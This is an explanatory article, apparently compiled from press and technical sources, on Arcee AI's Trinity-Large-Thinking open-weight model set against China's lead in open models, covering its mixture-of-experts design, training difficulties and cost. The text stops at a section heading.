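# Trinity-Large-Thinking as an American answer to China's lead in open-weight AI models

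## Open-weight models and China's lead before Trinity

Trinity-Large-Thinking is a large language model that Arcee AI, a San Francisco company of about 30 people, released on 1 April 2026 for anyone to download, alter and sell. Arcee's chief technology officer, Lucas Atkins, described it as "on many axes" the strongest open model from outside China. Chinese developers then dominated open models, as The Decoder's *Arcee AI spent half its venture capital* pointed out, although the strongest AI companies overall were American. China's lead in open models is why this one made the news despite coming from a small company.

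### Open weights, experts and training

A language model consists of billions of numbers, called parameters or weights, which training adjusts until the model predicts text well. Anyone who has the weights can run the model. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google keep the weights of their best models private and sell access over the internet, so these models are called closed. Developers of open-weight models publish the weights, usually on Hugging Face, the website where most of the field shares its work.

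People often call open-weight models open source, but the Open Source Initiative, whose definition of that term is standard, also expects developers to disclose their training data. Few still do. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki et al., 2025) examined 851,000 models on Hugging Face and found that the share of downloads going to models with disclosed training data fell from 79.3% in 2022 to 39% in 2025. In 2025, people downloaded models that were only open-weight more often than open-source ones for the first time. Nearly all the models in this report are open-weight only.

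A company that has the weights can run the model on its own machines, so its documents stay in-house and no supplier can withdraw or change the model. It can fine-tune the model by training it further on its own examples. Cursor, an American maker of coding software, built its Composer model by fine-tuning a large Chinese one, according to Interconnects' *8 plots that explain the state of open models*. The company can also distil the model by training a much smaller one on its answers, sometimes along with the probability it gave to each possible next word, until the smaller model does a narrow job nearly as well and far more cheaply. Which of these uses are legal depends on the licence. Apache 2.0, which Arcee chose, and MIT allow all of them, including commercially, and require little more than including the licence text with copies of the model.

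Models process text in tokens, units that are often parts of words. A conventional model uses every parameter to process every token, so the computation per token grows with the model's size. A mixture-of-experts model needs less computation because it uses only some of its parameters for each token. Its developer splits most of the network into sub-networks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few of them for each token. VentureBeat (2025) compared this to a call centre with 128 specialists, only a few of whom deal with each call. Trinity Large has 256 experts and uses four at a time. Together with the shared parts of the network, these four contain about 13 billion of the model's 400 billion parameters. These active parameters largely determine the computation per token, though all 400 billion still have to fit in memory. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B, a conventional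 model of almost the same total size, needs roughly thirty times as much computation per token.

Training has two stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in trillions of tokens of general text; the Chinese company Z.ai used 28.5 trillion for its GLM-5. This stage usually takes most of the computing and produces a base model, which can continue a text but follows instructions poorly. Post-training then uses example answers and reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts tasks and becomes more likely to repeat behaviour that succeeds. The resulting model can follow instructions, call software tools or, if it is a reasoning model, write out intermediate steps before it answers.

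Developers can build several models from one pretrained base. Atkins told Interconnects that Z.ai's GLM-4.6 and GLM-4.7 were made by further post-training GLM-4.5. VentureBeat reported that by the spring of 2026 some American companies, including Cursor and Nvidia, were releasing their own variants of Chinese models. Any claim to have built an American model therefore depends largely on who did the pretraining.

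### How the lead changed hands

*The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models released since ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. Lambert and Brand write for a campaign that wants more American open models, so they have a motive to find a Chinese lead. But their counts come from the platforms themselves, and other counts also suggest a Chinese lead.

Europe led at first. In December 2023, models from Mistral, a Paris company, were the basis for 57% of new derivatives, the versions that other people make by fine-tuning or otherwise adapting a published model. Meta, the owner of Facebook, then made its Llama family the standard. It released Llama 3 in April 2024 and Llama 3.1 in July in a wide range of sizes, and by August 44% of new derivatives were based on Llama models.

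China's rise began before most people outside the field noticed it. Alibaba's Qwen2.5, released in September 2024, started to draw developers away from Llama. In December the Hangzhou company DeepSeek released V3, which overtook the best American open model on Arena, a site where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers. In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters that anyone could download. OpenAI had released the full version of o1, the first widely used reasoning model, only the month before, and had kept it closed. By June 2025 V3 and R1 together handled as much as 75.6% of the open-model tokens on OpenRouter, a service that passes users' requests to many companies' models and publishes their usage.

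R1 also led other Chinese companies to release more on Hugging Face. Baidu went from no releases there in 2024 to more than 100 in 2025, and ByteDance and Tencent each made eight or nine times as many as the year before, according to Hugging Face (2026).

Meta replied with Llama 4 in April 2025, but the release went badly. VentureBeat later described a mixed reception, with reports of poor quality and manipulated benchmarks. Much of the criticism concerned Arena, where Meta had entered an experimental version tuned for conversation rather than the model it released. Alibaba released Qwen3 the same month. Llama's share of open-model tokens on OpenRouter fell from 37.4% in January to zero in August. OpenRouter gave Lambert and Brand data for only the ten most used open models, so the zero means only that no Llama model was in the top ten that month.

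Developers kept using the older Llama models, which were still the most downloaded Western models at the end of 2025, long after Meta had stopped updating them. So Llama 4 probably did less harm by losing users than by leaving a gap in the American supply of large open models. China had already led in quality for four months when Meta, the main American supplier of these models, retreated from the frontier.

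OpenAI filled part of the gap in August 2025 with gpt-oss, its first open-weight language models since GPT-2 in 2019. The two models have 20 billion and 120 billion parameters. The larger one activates only 5.1 billion per token and runs on a single H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip. It became the American baseline for the rest of the year and nearly retook the lead on the index of Artificial Analysis, an independent tester that combines several benchmarks into one score. Interconnects placed it slightly behind M2, which the Shanghai company MiniMax released that October.

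By December, OpenAI's two gpt-oss models were getting about as many downloads a month as all of DeepSeek's models, or all of Mistral's. VentureBeat wrote that month that equal or better alternatives had slowed their adoption, but the download counts seem the better evidence. The gpt-oss models clearly fell short in size, as the Chinese flagships had from about twice to more than eight times as many parameters.

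### The Chinese developers by March 2026

Lambert launched the ATOM campaign in August 2025 because Chinese companies had released so many capable models that summer. In January 2026, he guessed that at least ten large mixture-of-experts models had come from different Chinese developers in a year. The table below gives the latest large open model, as of March 2026, from each of the five Chinese developers whose models people compared with Trinity or its American rivals. It includes gpt-oss for comparison.

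| Developer | Model and release | Total parameters | Active parameters | Licence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Alibaba (Qwen) | Qwen3.5-397B-A17B, February 2026 | 397 billion | 17 billion | Apache 2.0 |
| Z.ai | GLM-5, February 2026 | 744 billion | 40 billion | MIT |
| MiniMax | M2.5, February 2026 | about 230 billion | about 10 billion | Permissive (MIT for the earlier M2) |
| Moonshot AI | Kimi K2.5, January 2026 | about 1 trillion | 32 billion | Modified MIT |
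| DeepSeek | V3.2, December 2025 | 671 billion | 37 billion | MIT |
| OpenAI (US) | gpt-oss-120b, August 2025 | 120 billion | 5.1 billion | Apache 2.0 |

Moonshot's modification requires only the largest commercial products to display the model's name, so for most businesses the Chinese licences were about as permissive as Arcee's.

Alibaba, an e-commerce and cloud company, has released about 400 Qwen models, far more than the other developers, and many are small enough to run on a laptop. DeepSeek releases a few very large models. Z.ai, until recently called Zhipu AI, began in 2019 as a spin-off from Tsinghua University in Beijing, and MiniMax was founded in 2022. Both listed on the Hong Kong stock exchange within a day of each other in January 2026. Moonshot, based in Beijing, makes the Kimi models, which are the largest of the group.

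The pace of releases was still rising that spring. *Latest open artifacts (#19)* (Brand and Lambert, 2026) listed new flagship models from Qwen, MiniMax, Z.ai and two other Chinese developers within about a month, and DeepSeek had yet to release its widely anticipated V4.

### How large the lead was

China's lead in quality was consistent but fairly narrow. The best Chinese open model stayed ahead of the best American one on Arena from December 2024 through January 2026. The top Chinese score on the Artificial Analysis index quadrupled in 18 months, reaching 68.4 in January 2026. *GLM-5 Scales Up* reported that GLM-5 took first place among open-weight models in February with a score of 50. That score is on a different scale, so the lower number does not mean that quality fell.

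Lambert and Brand noticed that China's lead in scores was much smaller than its lead in adoption. They explain this by saying that people who want an open model take the best one, so a small edge wins most users. This can only be part of the explanation, because about three quarters of the downloads they counted went to models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, which are far from the top of any ranking. At those sizes, Alibaba's habit of publishing a model for every purpose must have mattered at least as much.

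The shift toward Chinese models is most dramatic in Hugging Face downloads. In March 2025, American models had 177 million cumulative downloads and Chinese models had 97 million. China passed the United States in late July, and by March 2026 the totals were 1.15 billion for China, 723 million for the United States and 163 million for Europe.

Qwen accounts for most of the Chinese total, with 942 million downloads. Without it, the total would be a little over 200 million, less than half of Llama's. Six small Qwen3 models drew 32.9 million downloads in February 2026, about as many as all models from Z.ai, MiniMax, Moonshot, Mistral, Nvidia and OpenAI combined. The newer Chinese companies, whose models Arcee would compare with its own, were prominent in rankings but had only a small share of downloads.

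Downloads are a crude measure of use. Hugging Face counts one whenever a program requests a model's file, so automated test systems that repeatedly fetch small models add many downloads, while a company that copies a large model once and runs it for a year adds only one. Longpre and colleagues cleaned the data more strictly, counting one download per user per day, and found a much smaller gap between China and the United States. Among models created between August 2024 and August 2025, Chinese models drew 17.1% of downloads and American models 15.8%. More than half of downloads were of models from individuals and online communities, many of whom repackage the big companies' models. The count also includes image and speech models, and it ends just after China moved ahead. For the year to March 2026, Hugging Face put the Chinese share at 41%.

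Derivatives are better evidence of adoption than downloads because they take work to make. In February 2026, 70% of new derivatives on Hugging Face came from Chinese models. Qwen's share was 69% and Llama's was 11%. Hugging Face counted more than 113,000 models built on Qwen and found that Alibaba had more derivatives than Google and Meta combined. Luong (2026) argued in *Two Loops*, a paper for the commission that advises the US Congress on economic and security relations with China, that this adoption reinforces itself, because low prices and open weights attract users, whose adaptations improve the models and attract more users.

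Raw download totals are a poor way to judge a model of Trinity's size, because small models always get more downloads. To adjust for size, Lambert and Brand divided a model's downloads a given number of days after release by those of the tenth-ranked model of similar size at the same age. A score of 1 means level with tenth place. By this measure, gpt-oss-120b was one of the most successful models of the period, scoring 19 after a week and 20 after six months. GLM-5 reached 20 after a month, while DeepSeek's V3.2, despite its reputation, never reached 1.

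Qwen did not dominate among models above 250 billion parameters, where DeepSeek had 47% of downloads. Interconnects judged that this was the only scale at which anyone had a chance of competing with Qwen, and Arcee was about to enter the market there.

Use is the hardest to measure, because companies that run open models privately don't report it. The usual substitute is traffic on OpenRouter. Among open models alone, the Chinese share of its tokens rose from 2.8% to 72.7% in the 14 months to January 2026. *State of AI* (Aubakirova, Atallah and colleagues, 2025), a study by OpenRouter and the investment firm a16z, also counted closed models. It found that Chinese open models rose from as little as 1.2% of all tokens in late 2024 to nearly 30% in some weeks of 2025. Over the whole year they averaged 13.0%, just below the 13.7% for open models from elsewhere, while closed models from outside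 China had about 70%. The two sets of figures are consistent, because they use different totals and most of the Chinese growth came in the second half of 2025.

OpenRouter's customers are unusual, however. Longpre and colleagues looked at its data and chose not to rely on them, partly because the service attracts traffic for models that users cannot easily reach elsewhere. Its customers also switch models quickly. MiMo-V2-Flash, which the phone maker Xiaomi released in December 2025, had 27.2% of open-model tokens by January. These numbers are safer to read as a record of what price-conscious developers were trying than as market shares. The trend did continue, and in July 2026 all five of the most used models on OpenRouter were Chinese and open-weight, according to Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026).

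### The reported turn to closed models

In April 2026, though, many observers believed from about a month of news that the supply of Chinese open models was about to shrink.

Lin Junyang, the technical lead who had made Qwen one of the world's most popular model families, announced on 4 March that he was leaving, and reports of further resignations followed, according to Caixin's *In Profile* (2026). The head of Qwen's post-training left too, and the leader of its coding models had reportedly gone to Meta in January. Nobody confirmed a reason, but Recode China AI's *Alibaba Qwen's Lead Just Stepped Down. Is China's Open-Source Moment at Risk?* (2026) pointed to a reorganisation that would have broken up Lin's team and to pressure on the research group to start earning money. One investor thought losing the whole group could set Qwen back six months to a year, according to KrASIA's *Alibaba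 scrambles after sudden departure of Qwen tech lead*.

In mid-March, Z.ai released GLM-5-Turbo, a version of GLM-5 for agents (models that call tools in a loop until a task is done), but kept its weights closed. MiniMax also kept the weights closed when it released M2.7 on 18 March. Alibaba then released three closed models in three days, ending with Qwen3.6-Plus on 2 April (Ding, 2026, *Alibaba unveils third closed-source AI model in focus on profit*).

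ChinaTalk's *China's AI Companies Are Going Closed Source* concluded that Chinese AI companies in general were moving away from open models, and gave money as the cause. Gulf investors, for instance, had put about $100 million into MiniMax and Zhipu but about $15 billion into Anthropic and OpenAI. CIW News' *MiniMax closes its weights as China's open-source era fades* (2026) reported that MiniMax had lost $512 million in the first nine months of 2025. Losses like that give a company an obvious reason to stop giving away its best product. Meta seemed to be heading the same way. Chang's *Alibaba and Meta retreat from open-source AI* described its plans for a mixture of open and closed models.

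There were grounds for doubt even then. Alibaba said it would keep releasing open models, and Z.ai promised to use what it had learned from GLM-5-Turbo in its next open model. VentureBeat read the episode as a move towards the American companies' mixed approach of using open models to win users and closed ones to earn money. Recode China AI expected Alibaba to invest less in openness, but argued that weaker companies could hardly charge for closed models while DeepSeek gave better ones away. Closed products were also hardly new in China. Qwen's predecessor had been closed, and MiniMax had favoured closed models before R1. By August, Alibaba and MiniMax were again announcing open releases, as Zhang (2026) reported in *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*.

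Arcee released Trinity-Large-Thinking the day before Qwen3.6-Plus came out. VentureBeat therefore presented Trinity as a candidate to take over from Meta and the Chinese laboratories, which both seemed to be retreating from open-weight models.

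## How Arcee trained Trinity Large for about $20 million

Until the summer of 2025, Arcee depended on the kind of open models it would later try to replace. Mark McQuade, a former Hugging Face employee, founded the company in 2023 to adapt such models to large organisations' data. Kaminer reported in Refresh Miami that Arcee built small language models for clients in law, healthcare, insurance and finance who wanted to run them in their own private clouds. Its engineers post-trained Llama or Mistral models on a client's material. They also wrote MergeKit, a popular program that combines the weights of several models into one. They did most of their post-training on just 64 Nvidia H100 chips.

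### Why Arcee turned to pretraining

By 2025 Arcee was running out of models to build on. McQuade told Interconnects that Meta had pulled back and Mistral had largely stopped publishing its models in full, which left mainly Chinese ones. Arcee built on Qwen for a time but stopped because clients did not want Chinese models. McQuade told VentureBeat that large organisations were "unable to use Chinese based architectures". Customers probably were objecting, since a small company would hardly give up the best free starting point otherwise, though Arcee has a reason to stress this because it now sells the alternative.

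Atkins also disliked depending on other companies' decisions. If Arcee failed, he wanted it to be because its own work was poor, not because another company had stopped releasing good models.

Arcee AI's *The Trinity Manifesto*, published in December 2025, gave more technical reasons for training its own models. On certain demanding tasks, further post-training was bringing smaller and smaller gains, and the remaining errors occurred because the base model lacked the necessary abilities. Compliance officers were asking what data had gone into a model and under which licences, which Arcee could not answer for a model it had not trained. The company also expected future applications to keep learning from their users, and it would need control of the whole training process to build them.

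McQuade also saw a commercial opportunity. A start-up could not outspend OpenAI or Google on closed models, but few American companies were training large open ones.

He and Atkins date the decision to July 2025. Arcee had $30 million in the bank, and McQuade proposed to spend 65% to 70% of it, as he later told Garfinkle (2026) in *Arcee AI trained four models for $20 million*. The company also gave up most of its customer work, because the 13 people who would build the new models were the ones who trained models for clients. On 30 July, *Arcee AI Raises Strategic Round Led by Prosperity7 and M12* (McQuade, 2025) still presented Arcee as a maker of compact models for businesses.

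### Three smaller models

By then Arcee had pretrained one model of its own, AFM-4.5B, which it released that July. Arcee trained this conventional 4.5-billion-parameter model on about 8 trillion tokens to find out whether it could pretrain a model. At first the licence required companies with revenue above roughly $1.7 million to pay. Atkins concluded that this gained Arcee little, since its business was customising models, and the company switched to Apache 2.0.

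Arcee trained the next two models as practice for the large one. Trinity Mini, with 26 billion parameters, of which 3 billion are active, let the team learn cheaply how to train a mixture-of-experts model. Arcee built Trinity Nano, with 6 billion parameters and 1 billion active, because it had spare computing time and wanted to try a small model with unusually many layers. It trained each model on 10 trillion tokens using 512 Nvidia H200 chips, which took a little over 30 days for Nano and about 45 for Mini.

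Arcee released Trinity Mini and Trinity Nano on 1 December 2025. Mini was a finished reasoning model, which the company soon used for jobs such as monitoring social media for comments about Trinity. Nano was an experiment, which Arcee called charming but warned might be unstable.

Arcee changed its plans for Trinity Large after training Mini and Nano. Moving those models from the pretraining cluster to its old 64 chips for post-training had caused so much trouble that the team built post-training into the main software for Trinity Large. But those earlier runs could not show how a much sparser model would behave, and the worst problems involved that sparsity.

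### The design of Trinity Large

The main source for the design is *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar and colleagues, 2026), a paper by Arcee and two partner companies. Each token passes through 60 layers. Every layer first applies attention, which lets the model draw on earlier tokens, and then a second stage that processes each token separately. In the first six layers, the second stage is conventional. In the other 54, it contains 256 experts, from which the router picks four for each token, and one shared expert that processes every token.

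*Trinity Large*, Arcee AI's January 2026 announcement, gave the share of experts in use as 1.56%, or 4 out of 256. VentureBeat mistook this for the share of parameters and reported that "only 1.56% (13B parameters)" were active. The 13 billion active parameters are about 3.25% of the model's 400 billion.

The dimensions in the technical report explain the difference. Each expert has about 28 million parameters, so the experts in all 54 layers have about 391 billion. The four chosen in each layer add up to 6.1 billion across those layers, or 1.56% of that. The other 7 billion or so active parameters are in the parts that process every token, namely attention, the shared experts, the six conventional layers and the tables that convert tokens into numbers and back.

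The two percentages can rank models differently, as the table shows. Llama 4 Maverick uses a smaller share of its experts than Trinity Large but a larger share of its parameters.

| Model | Experts chosen per token | Share of experts | Share of parameters active |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trinity Large | 4 of 256 | 1.56% | 3.3% |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 1 of 128 | 0.78% | 4.3% |
| MiniMax-M2 | 8 of 256 | 3.13% | 4.3% |
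| DeepSeek-V3 | 8 of 256 | 3.13% | 5.5% |
| GLM-4.5 | 8 of 160 | 5.0% | 9.0% |
| Qwen3-235B-A22B | 8 of 128 | 6.25% | 9.4% |

Arcee made the model this sparse because it could afford only a little over 30 days on the cluster, and having so few active parameters let it train on more tokens in that time. The sparsity also makes the model faster for customers to run. Arcee said it was two to three times as fast as similar-sized models on the same hardware.

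Attention is the other large use of computation, especially with long texts. In ordinary attention, the model compares each token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the work. Trinity Large does this in only one layer out of four, called a global layer. In the other three, called local layers, it compares each token with only the most recent 4,096. Information from further back still reaches the local layers through the global ones.

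The arrangement also made it easy to lengthen the context, the amount of text that the model can handle at once. Arcee pretrained on sequences of 8,192 tokens and then trained briefly on sequences of 256,000, widening only the global layers. It tested the model by hiding several items in a long text and asking it to find particular ones. The model scored 0.994 out of 1 at 256,000 tokens and 0.976 at 512,000, twice the length it had trained on, but only 0.42 at a million. The test doesn't measure how well the model reasons about a long document, which is much harder than finding planted items.

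Arcee's riskiest choice was the optimiser, the procedure that turns a model's errors into changes to its weights. Most developers used AdamW, which sets the size of each weight's change from that weight's recent history. Arcee chose Muon, which works on whole matrices of weights and evens out the proposed change to each matrix so that a few directions do not dominate. Models trained this way usually need fewer tokens to reach the same quality. They can also learn from larger batches, the groups of text that a model processes between updates, which helps keep thousands of chips busy. Trinity Large began with batches of about 100 million tokens and moved to 134 million after 4.9 trillion tokens of training.

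Muon had become popular among hobbyists who compete to train small models quickly. Arcee trusted it at scale mainly because Moonshot had used it for Kimi. Atkins admitted that nobody had published a comparison of the two optimisers at that size, and Lambert said his own institute would have wanted much more evidence first. Arcee had time for only one attempt, so it relied on methods that had worked for other, mostly Chinese, developers. Trinity's experts and router follow DeepSeek's designs, its gate on the attention output comes from Qwen researchers, and the practice of increasing the batch size during training follows MiniMax.

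### The collapsing experts

The first ten days on the large cluster went badly. Each attempt began well, with training curves like those of Mini and Nano. After around a trillion tokens, the router began sending more tokens to some experts and fewer to others, until some were effectively unused and the model stopped improving. At the speed of the final run, a trillion tokens took about two days, so ten days allowed perhaps five attempts.

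Mixture-of-experts models are always at risk of sending too many tokens to a few experts. An expert that receives more tokens gets more training, becomes more useful and so attracts still more tokens. Developers have to counteract this, and Arcee started with the method DeepSeek had used for V3.

In this method the router gives each expert a score between 0 and 1 for each token. It then adds a bias, a number that belongs to the expert and does not depend on the token, and picks the four experts with the highest totals. The bias affects only which experts the router picks. When the model combines the experts' outputs, it weights them by the original scores. After each training step, the software counts how many tokens each expert received and adjusts its bias:

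*b* ← *b* + *γ* · sign(*n̄* − *n*)

Here *b* is the expert's bias, *n* is the number of tokens it received, and *n̄* is the average over all experts. The sign function gives +1 for an expert with too few tokens and −1 for one with too many, so the bias moves by the same small amount, *γ*, whether the expert is 1% or 300% over the average.

That works while the bias is far from its ideal value, but a fixed step overshoots when the bias is close. The expert goes from receiving slightly too many tokens to slightly too few, the next step pushes it back, and the bias never settles. This happens to all the experts in a layer at once, and the combined size of their steps grows with the square root of the number of experts, from about 11*γ* for the 128 in Mini and Nano to 16*γ* for 256.

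Arcee's replacement has the ungainly name of Soft-clamped Momentum Expert Bias Updates, or SMEBU. For each expert, it works as follows:

1. Measure the imbalance as a fraction of the average load: *v* = (*n̄* − *n*) / *n̄*.
2. Turn this into a correction with a maximum size: *d* = 0.0005 · tanh(2*v*).
3. Subtract the average correction over all experts, so that the biases do not drift up or down together.
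4. Mix the result half and half with the previous step's movement: *m* ← 0.5*m* + 0.5*d*.
5. Move the bias by that amount: *b* ← *b* + *m*.

The soft clamp is the tanh function, which is almost a straight line near zero and flattens out towards +1 and −1. An expert with 1% too many tokens gets a correction of about 0.00001, one with 10% too many gets 0.0001, and one with double its share gets 0.00048. The corrections therefore shrink as the loads even out, unlike a fixed step. However overloaded an expert becomes, its correction exceeds 0.0005 by at most the small adjustment in step 3. Arcee also tried corrections proportional to the imbalance, with no limit. These evened out the loads quickly, but training later became unstable.

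Momentum, in step 4, reduces the remaining jitter. If an expert's correction stays the same from step to step, *m* builds up to the full size of *d*. If the corrections alternate between plus and minus, they largely cancel, and the bias moves by only a third of *d* at each step.

All this makes sense as mathematics, but there is little evidence that it is what saved the run. Arcee first tried gentler remedies, such as a lower learning rate (smaller changes to the weights at each step), and each of them only delayed the collapse. With time running out, it then made six changes at once. SMEBU, which the team had briefly tested at very small scale, was one of them. The team also:

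- went back from 8-bit to 16-bit arithmetic in the main calculations;
- increased the number of conventional layers at the start from three to six;
- added a small penalty for uneven loads within a single sequence of text;
- stopped tokens from attending to unrelated documents packed into the same sequence;
- added z-loss, a small penalty that keeps the model's output scores from growing without limit.

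The collapse did not come back. Sirovatka and colleagues say they had no time to test the changes separately. The Decoder reported that the old balancing rule was the root cause, but the technical report presents this only as a hypothesis. It may not be the whole explanation, because DeepSeek trained V3 with fixed steps and the same number of experts, though it used eight per token, and Arcee's own Mini and Nano trained smoothly with nearly the same rule.

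Z-loss is the only change that cannot have stopped the collapse, because a bug had set its strength to zero. The team turned it on partway through the run, when the output scores kept growing, but had to use a hundredth of the planned strength because anything higher made training unstable.

The extra conventional layers also made the model smaller than the 420 billion parameters Arcee had announced in the December manifesto. Replacing three layers of experts, each with about 7 billion parameters, brought the total down to just under 400 billion.

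The completed run had no sudden jumps in error, and NVIDIA's account of the project presents it as proof that such models can reach this size reliably. But earlier attempts failed, and another developer who wanted to train an equally sparse model would still not know which of Arcee's changes to copy.

### Seventeen trillion tokens

DatologyAI, a company that selects and prepares training data, supplied all the text for pretraining. It assembled 20 trillion tokens for Trinity Large, covering English, 14 other languages, code and science, and Arcee trained on 17 trillion of them. The mixture changed over three phases, with more code, mathematics and science and less general web text towards the end. Arcee's announcement gives the phases as 10, 4 and 3 trillion tokens, but the technical report describes a sample in the proportions 13 to 4 to 3, which would make the first phase about 11 trillion.

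More than 8 trillion of the tokens DatologyAI prepared were synthetic, mostly rewritten from existing text. Its software picked good web pages and had language models rephrase them, for instance as questions and answers, in the style of a textbook or more compactly. This produced about 6.5 trillion tokens of web text, 1 trillion in other languages and 800 billion of code. The aim was to get more out of each good source, since a model learns more from training on a rephrased page than from training on the same page again.

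DatologyAI produced more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for the full 20-trillion-token dataset, from which Arcee sampled 17 trillion for training. If Arcee sampled evenly, the model trained on about 7 trillion synthetic tokens, or roughly two fifths of the total. The Decoder reported more than 8 trillion of the 17 trillion as synthetic, but that count applies to the full dataset.

In its rush, Arcee had to finalise the tokeniser, which splits text into tokens, before the multilingual data were ready. The tokeniser is very efficient in English, but needs about 12% more tokens than DeepSeek's for the same Chinese text, which makes Chinese slower and more expensive to process.

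In the first two phases of training, long documents filled batch after batch, so the model could train on too much of one subject at a time. Before the third phase, the team added a buffer from which the software draws pieces of thousands of documents at random. The variation in error from one step to the next then fell by a factor of 2.4. Part of that drop may be due to a change in the training data at the same time, but a small separate experiment also showed a clear benefit from the buffer.

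### Brand-new chips

The cluster came from Prime Intellect, a San Francisco company that rents out computing power and does its own AI research. Its engineers also adapted the training software, and the reinforcement learning ran on Prime Intellect's program. Two of its employees are listed first on the technical report. The company also supplied up to 2,048 H100 chips at a time, which DatologyAI used to rewrite the training text.

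Arcee trained Trinity Large on 2,048 B300s, which were then Nvidia's newest data-centre chips. Atkins told VentureBeat that the 33-day run would have taken two to three months on the previous generation of chips, and that newer models would have overtaken Trinity by then. Arcee believed the run was the largest publicly disclosed pretraining run on B300s.

Being first caused technical problems. Chips failed intermittently until the suppliers updated the chips' built-in software, and the data centre once took the cluster offline for a couple of days to fix bugs. Early versions of PyTorch, the standard software for training neural networks, did not fully support the B300, and some later ones ran more slowly on it, so the team had to search through the daily releases for one that worked well. In *Trinity Large & torchtitan*, a talk on the project, Sirovatka (2026) joked about having to tell colleagues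 that an upgrade had just cut their speed by 10%. An alarm went off whenever three minutes passed without a completed training step.

Arcee and its partners did not publish how much of the chips' capacity they used, as Lockwood pointed out in notes on the model, but it can be roughly estimated. Training takes about six arithmetic operations per active parameter per token, or about 1.3 × 10²⁴ operations for the whole run, which works out to about 230 trillion per second for each chip. Nvidia rates the B300 at more than 2,000 trillion per second for 16-bit arithmetic, so the run used only about a tenth of the theoretical maximum. Very sparse models tend to use little of the chips' capacity because the chips spend much of their time moving data between experts. The run was cheap because the model needs so little computation per token, not because Arcee used the hardware unusually efficiently.

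### Preview and TrueBase

Arcee released three versions of Trinity Large, all from the same training run, on 27 January 2026. In *A Dream of Spring for Open-Weight LLMs*, a survey of new model designs, Raschka (2026) admitted that he had not noticed the company before.

Trinity-Large-Preview was the version for ordinary users. Pretraining had taken most of the cluster time, so the post-training was light. Post-training used 20 billion tokens of example answers, followed by a short round of reinforcement learning, according to Arcee AI's model card, *Trinity-Large-Preview*. Many of the coding examples were complete records of an agent editing files, running tests and trying again. Preview is not a reasoning model. Arcee was training a reasoning version but held it back because its answers took many more tokens and were not yet useful enough to justify them.

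The company compared Preview with Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, a model of the same total size released nine months earlier. Preview scored higher on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam (87.2 against 85.5), and on the AIME 2025 mathematics competition (24.0 against 19.3). It scored lower on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the exam (75.2 against 80.5), and on the graduate-level science questions of GPQA Diamond (63.3 against 69.8). The two models were roughly level, which was not much of an achievement in early 2026 because Maverick had disappointed so many people.

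Arcee cared more about how the base models compared. In its own tests, Trinity-Large-Base, the version trained on all 17 trillion tokens, scored close to the base model of GLM-4.5, which Arcee had chosen as its target the summer before. GLM-4.5 has about two and a half times as many active parameters as Trinity. Z.ai had since improved greatly on GLM-4.5 through post-training alone, so Arcee had some reason to expect a similar gain from post-training its own model.

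The third version, Arcee AI's *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, was for researchers. It is a copy of the model after 10 trillion tokens, before Arcee began lowering the learning rate or adding examples of instructions and answers to the data. Developers now commonly add such examples late in pretraining to make post-training easier. As a result, most published base models already behave a little like assistants, and researchers cannot easily tell which behaviors came from plain text and which from the examples. With TrueBase and Base, they can compare the same model before and after these changes.

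Arcee published TrueBase's weights but not its training text, so an auditor can test how the model behaves but not check what it learned from. VentureBeat therefore overstated the case when it suggested that TrueBase would also let regulated industries carry out authentic audits.

### What the $20 million paid for

In the January announcement, Arcee AI said it spent a total of $20 million on four models in six months, including computing, salaries, data, storage and operations. Dina (2026), in *Arcee AI raises Series B at a $1bn+ valuation*, also reported that the sum covered the whole 2025 line-up. The four models are presumably AFM-4.5B, Nano, Mini and Large.

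Other reports, including The Decoder's, attributed the figure to Trinity Large alone. VentureBeat wrote in January that the model had cost about $20 million to train over 33 days, and again in April that Arcee had committed the money to a single run.

Training Trinity Large on 2,048 chips for 33 days took about 1.62 million chip-hours. If the whole $20 million had gone to that run, each chip-hour would have cost $12.33. The money also had to cover everything else, so the true price must have been well below that.

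A rough budget gives a limit on what Arcee could have paid per B300 hour. Mini and Nano together used about 920,000 H200 hours. Atkins estimated that a B300 was about twice as fast as the previous generation. If an H200 also cost half as much per hour, those hours would have cost the same as 460,000 B300 hours. Suppose that 30 employees cost $200,000 each a year, or $3 million for the six months. That leaves $17 million for the equivalent of 2.08 million B300 hours across all three models, or about $8.20 an hour. If the ten days of failed starts were in addition to the 33 days, the limit falls to about $6.60. Spending on data, storage and post-training would lower it further.

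Arcee's $20 million total is believable if it rented B300s for around $6 an hour or less. The main run would have cost $6.5 million at $4 an hour and $9.7 million at $6. Neither the announcement nor the technical report gives the rate that Prime Intellect charged, and a partner that shared in the research and publicity may have offered a discount. The total is Arcee's own figure, and it may not be what another company would pay to do the same.

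For the same reason, the sum is hard to compare with the cost of DeepSeek's famously cheap training run, which Garfinkle recalled was reported as under $6 million. That figure covered only chip time for the final version of V3, not salaries, data or earlier experiments. On the same basis, Trinity Large probably cost between $6 million and $10 million.

Reports of how much of its money Arcee risked also vary, from 40% to 70%, because they use different totals. VentureBeat put the company's total funding at just under $50 million, of which $20 million is a little over 40%, or "nearly half". McQuade's 65% to 70% refers to the $30 million still in the bank when he made the decision, and comes to between $19.5 million and $21 million.

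VentureBeat wrote that the $24 million round of 2024 had brought Arcee's total funding to nearly $50 million, but that round and the $5.5 million Arcee had raised before add up to only $29.5 million. Most of the remaining $20 million or so probably came from the round that McQuade announced in July 2025, for which Arcee gave no amount. If so, investors in that round gave a maker of compact models about as much money as it then spent on moving to large ones.

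By January 2026 Arcee had perhaps $10 million left and little income from customers. It still had to finish the reasoning version, and McQuade told Interconnects that the company would have to raise more money.

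## The April 2026 release and its scores against Chinese models

Trinity-Large-Thinking came out nine weeks after Preview, from the same pretrained base. Arcee had spent the time on post-training, which it had kept short in January, and Preview's users had noticed. Some found that it struggled with multi-step instructions and was "underwhelming" as an agent, VentureBeat reported. This was a problem because Arcee hoped to compete on agents. In the launch post, *Trinity-Large-Thinking*, Atkins (2026) admitted that the company had never expected to build the best open coding model with the money and time it had. It wanted a model that could run agents around the clock at a low price.

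### From Preview to Thinking

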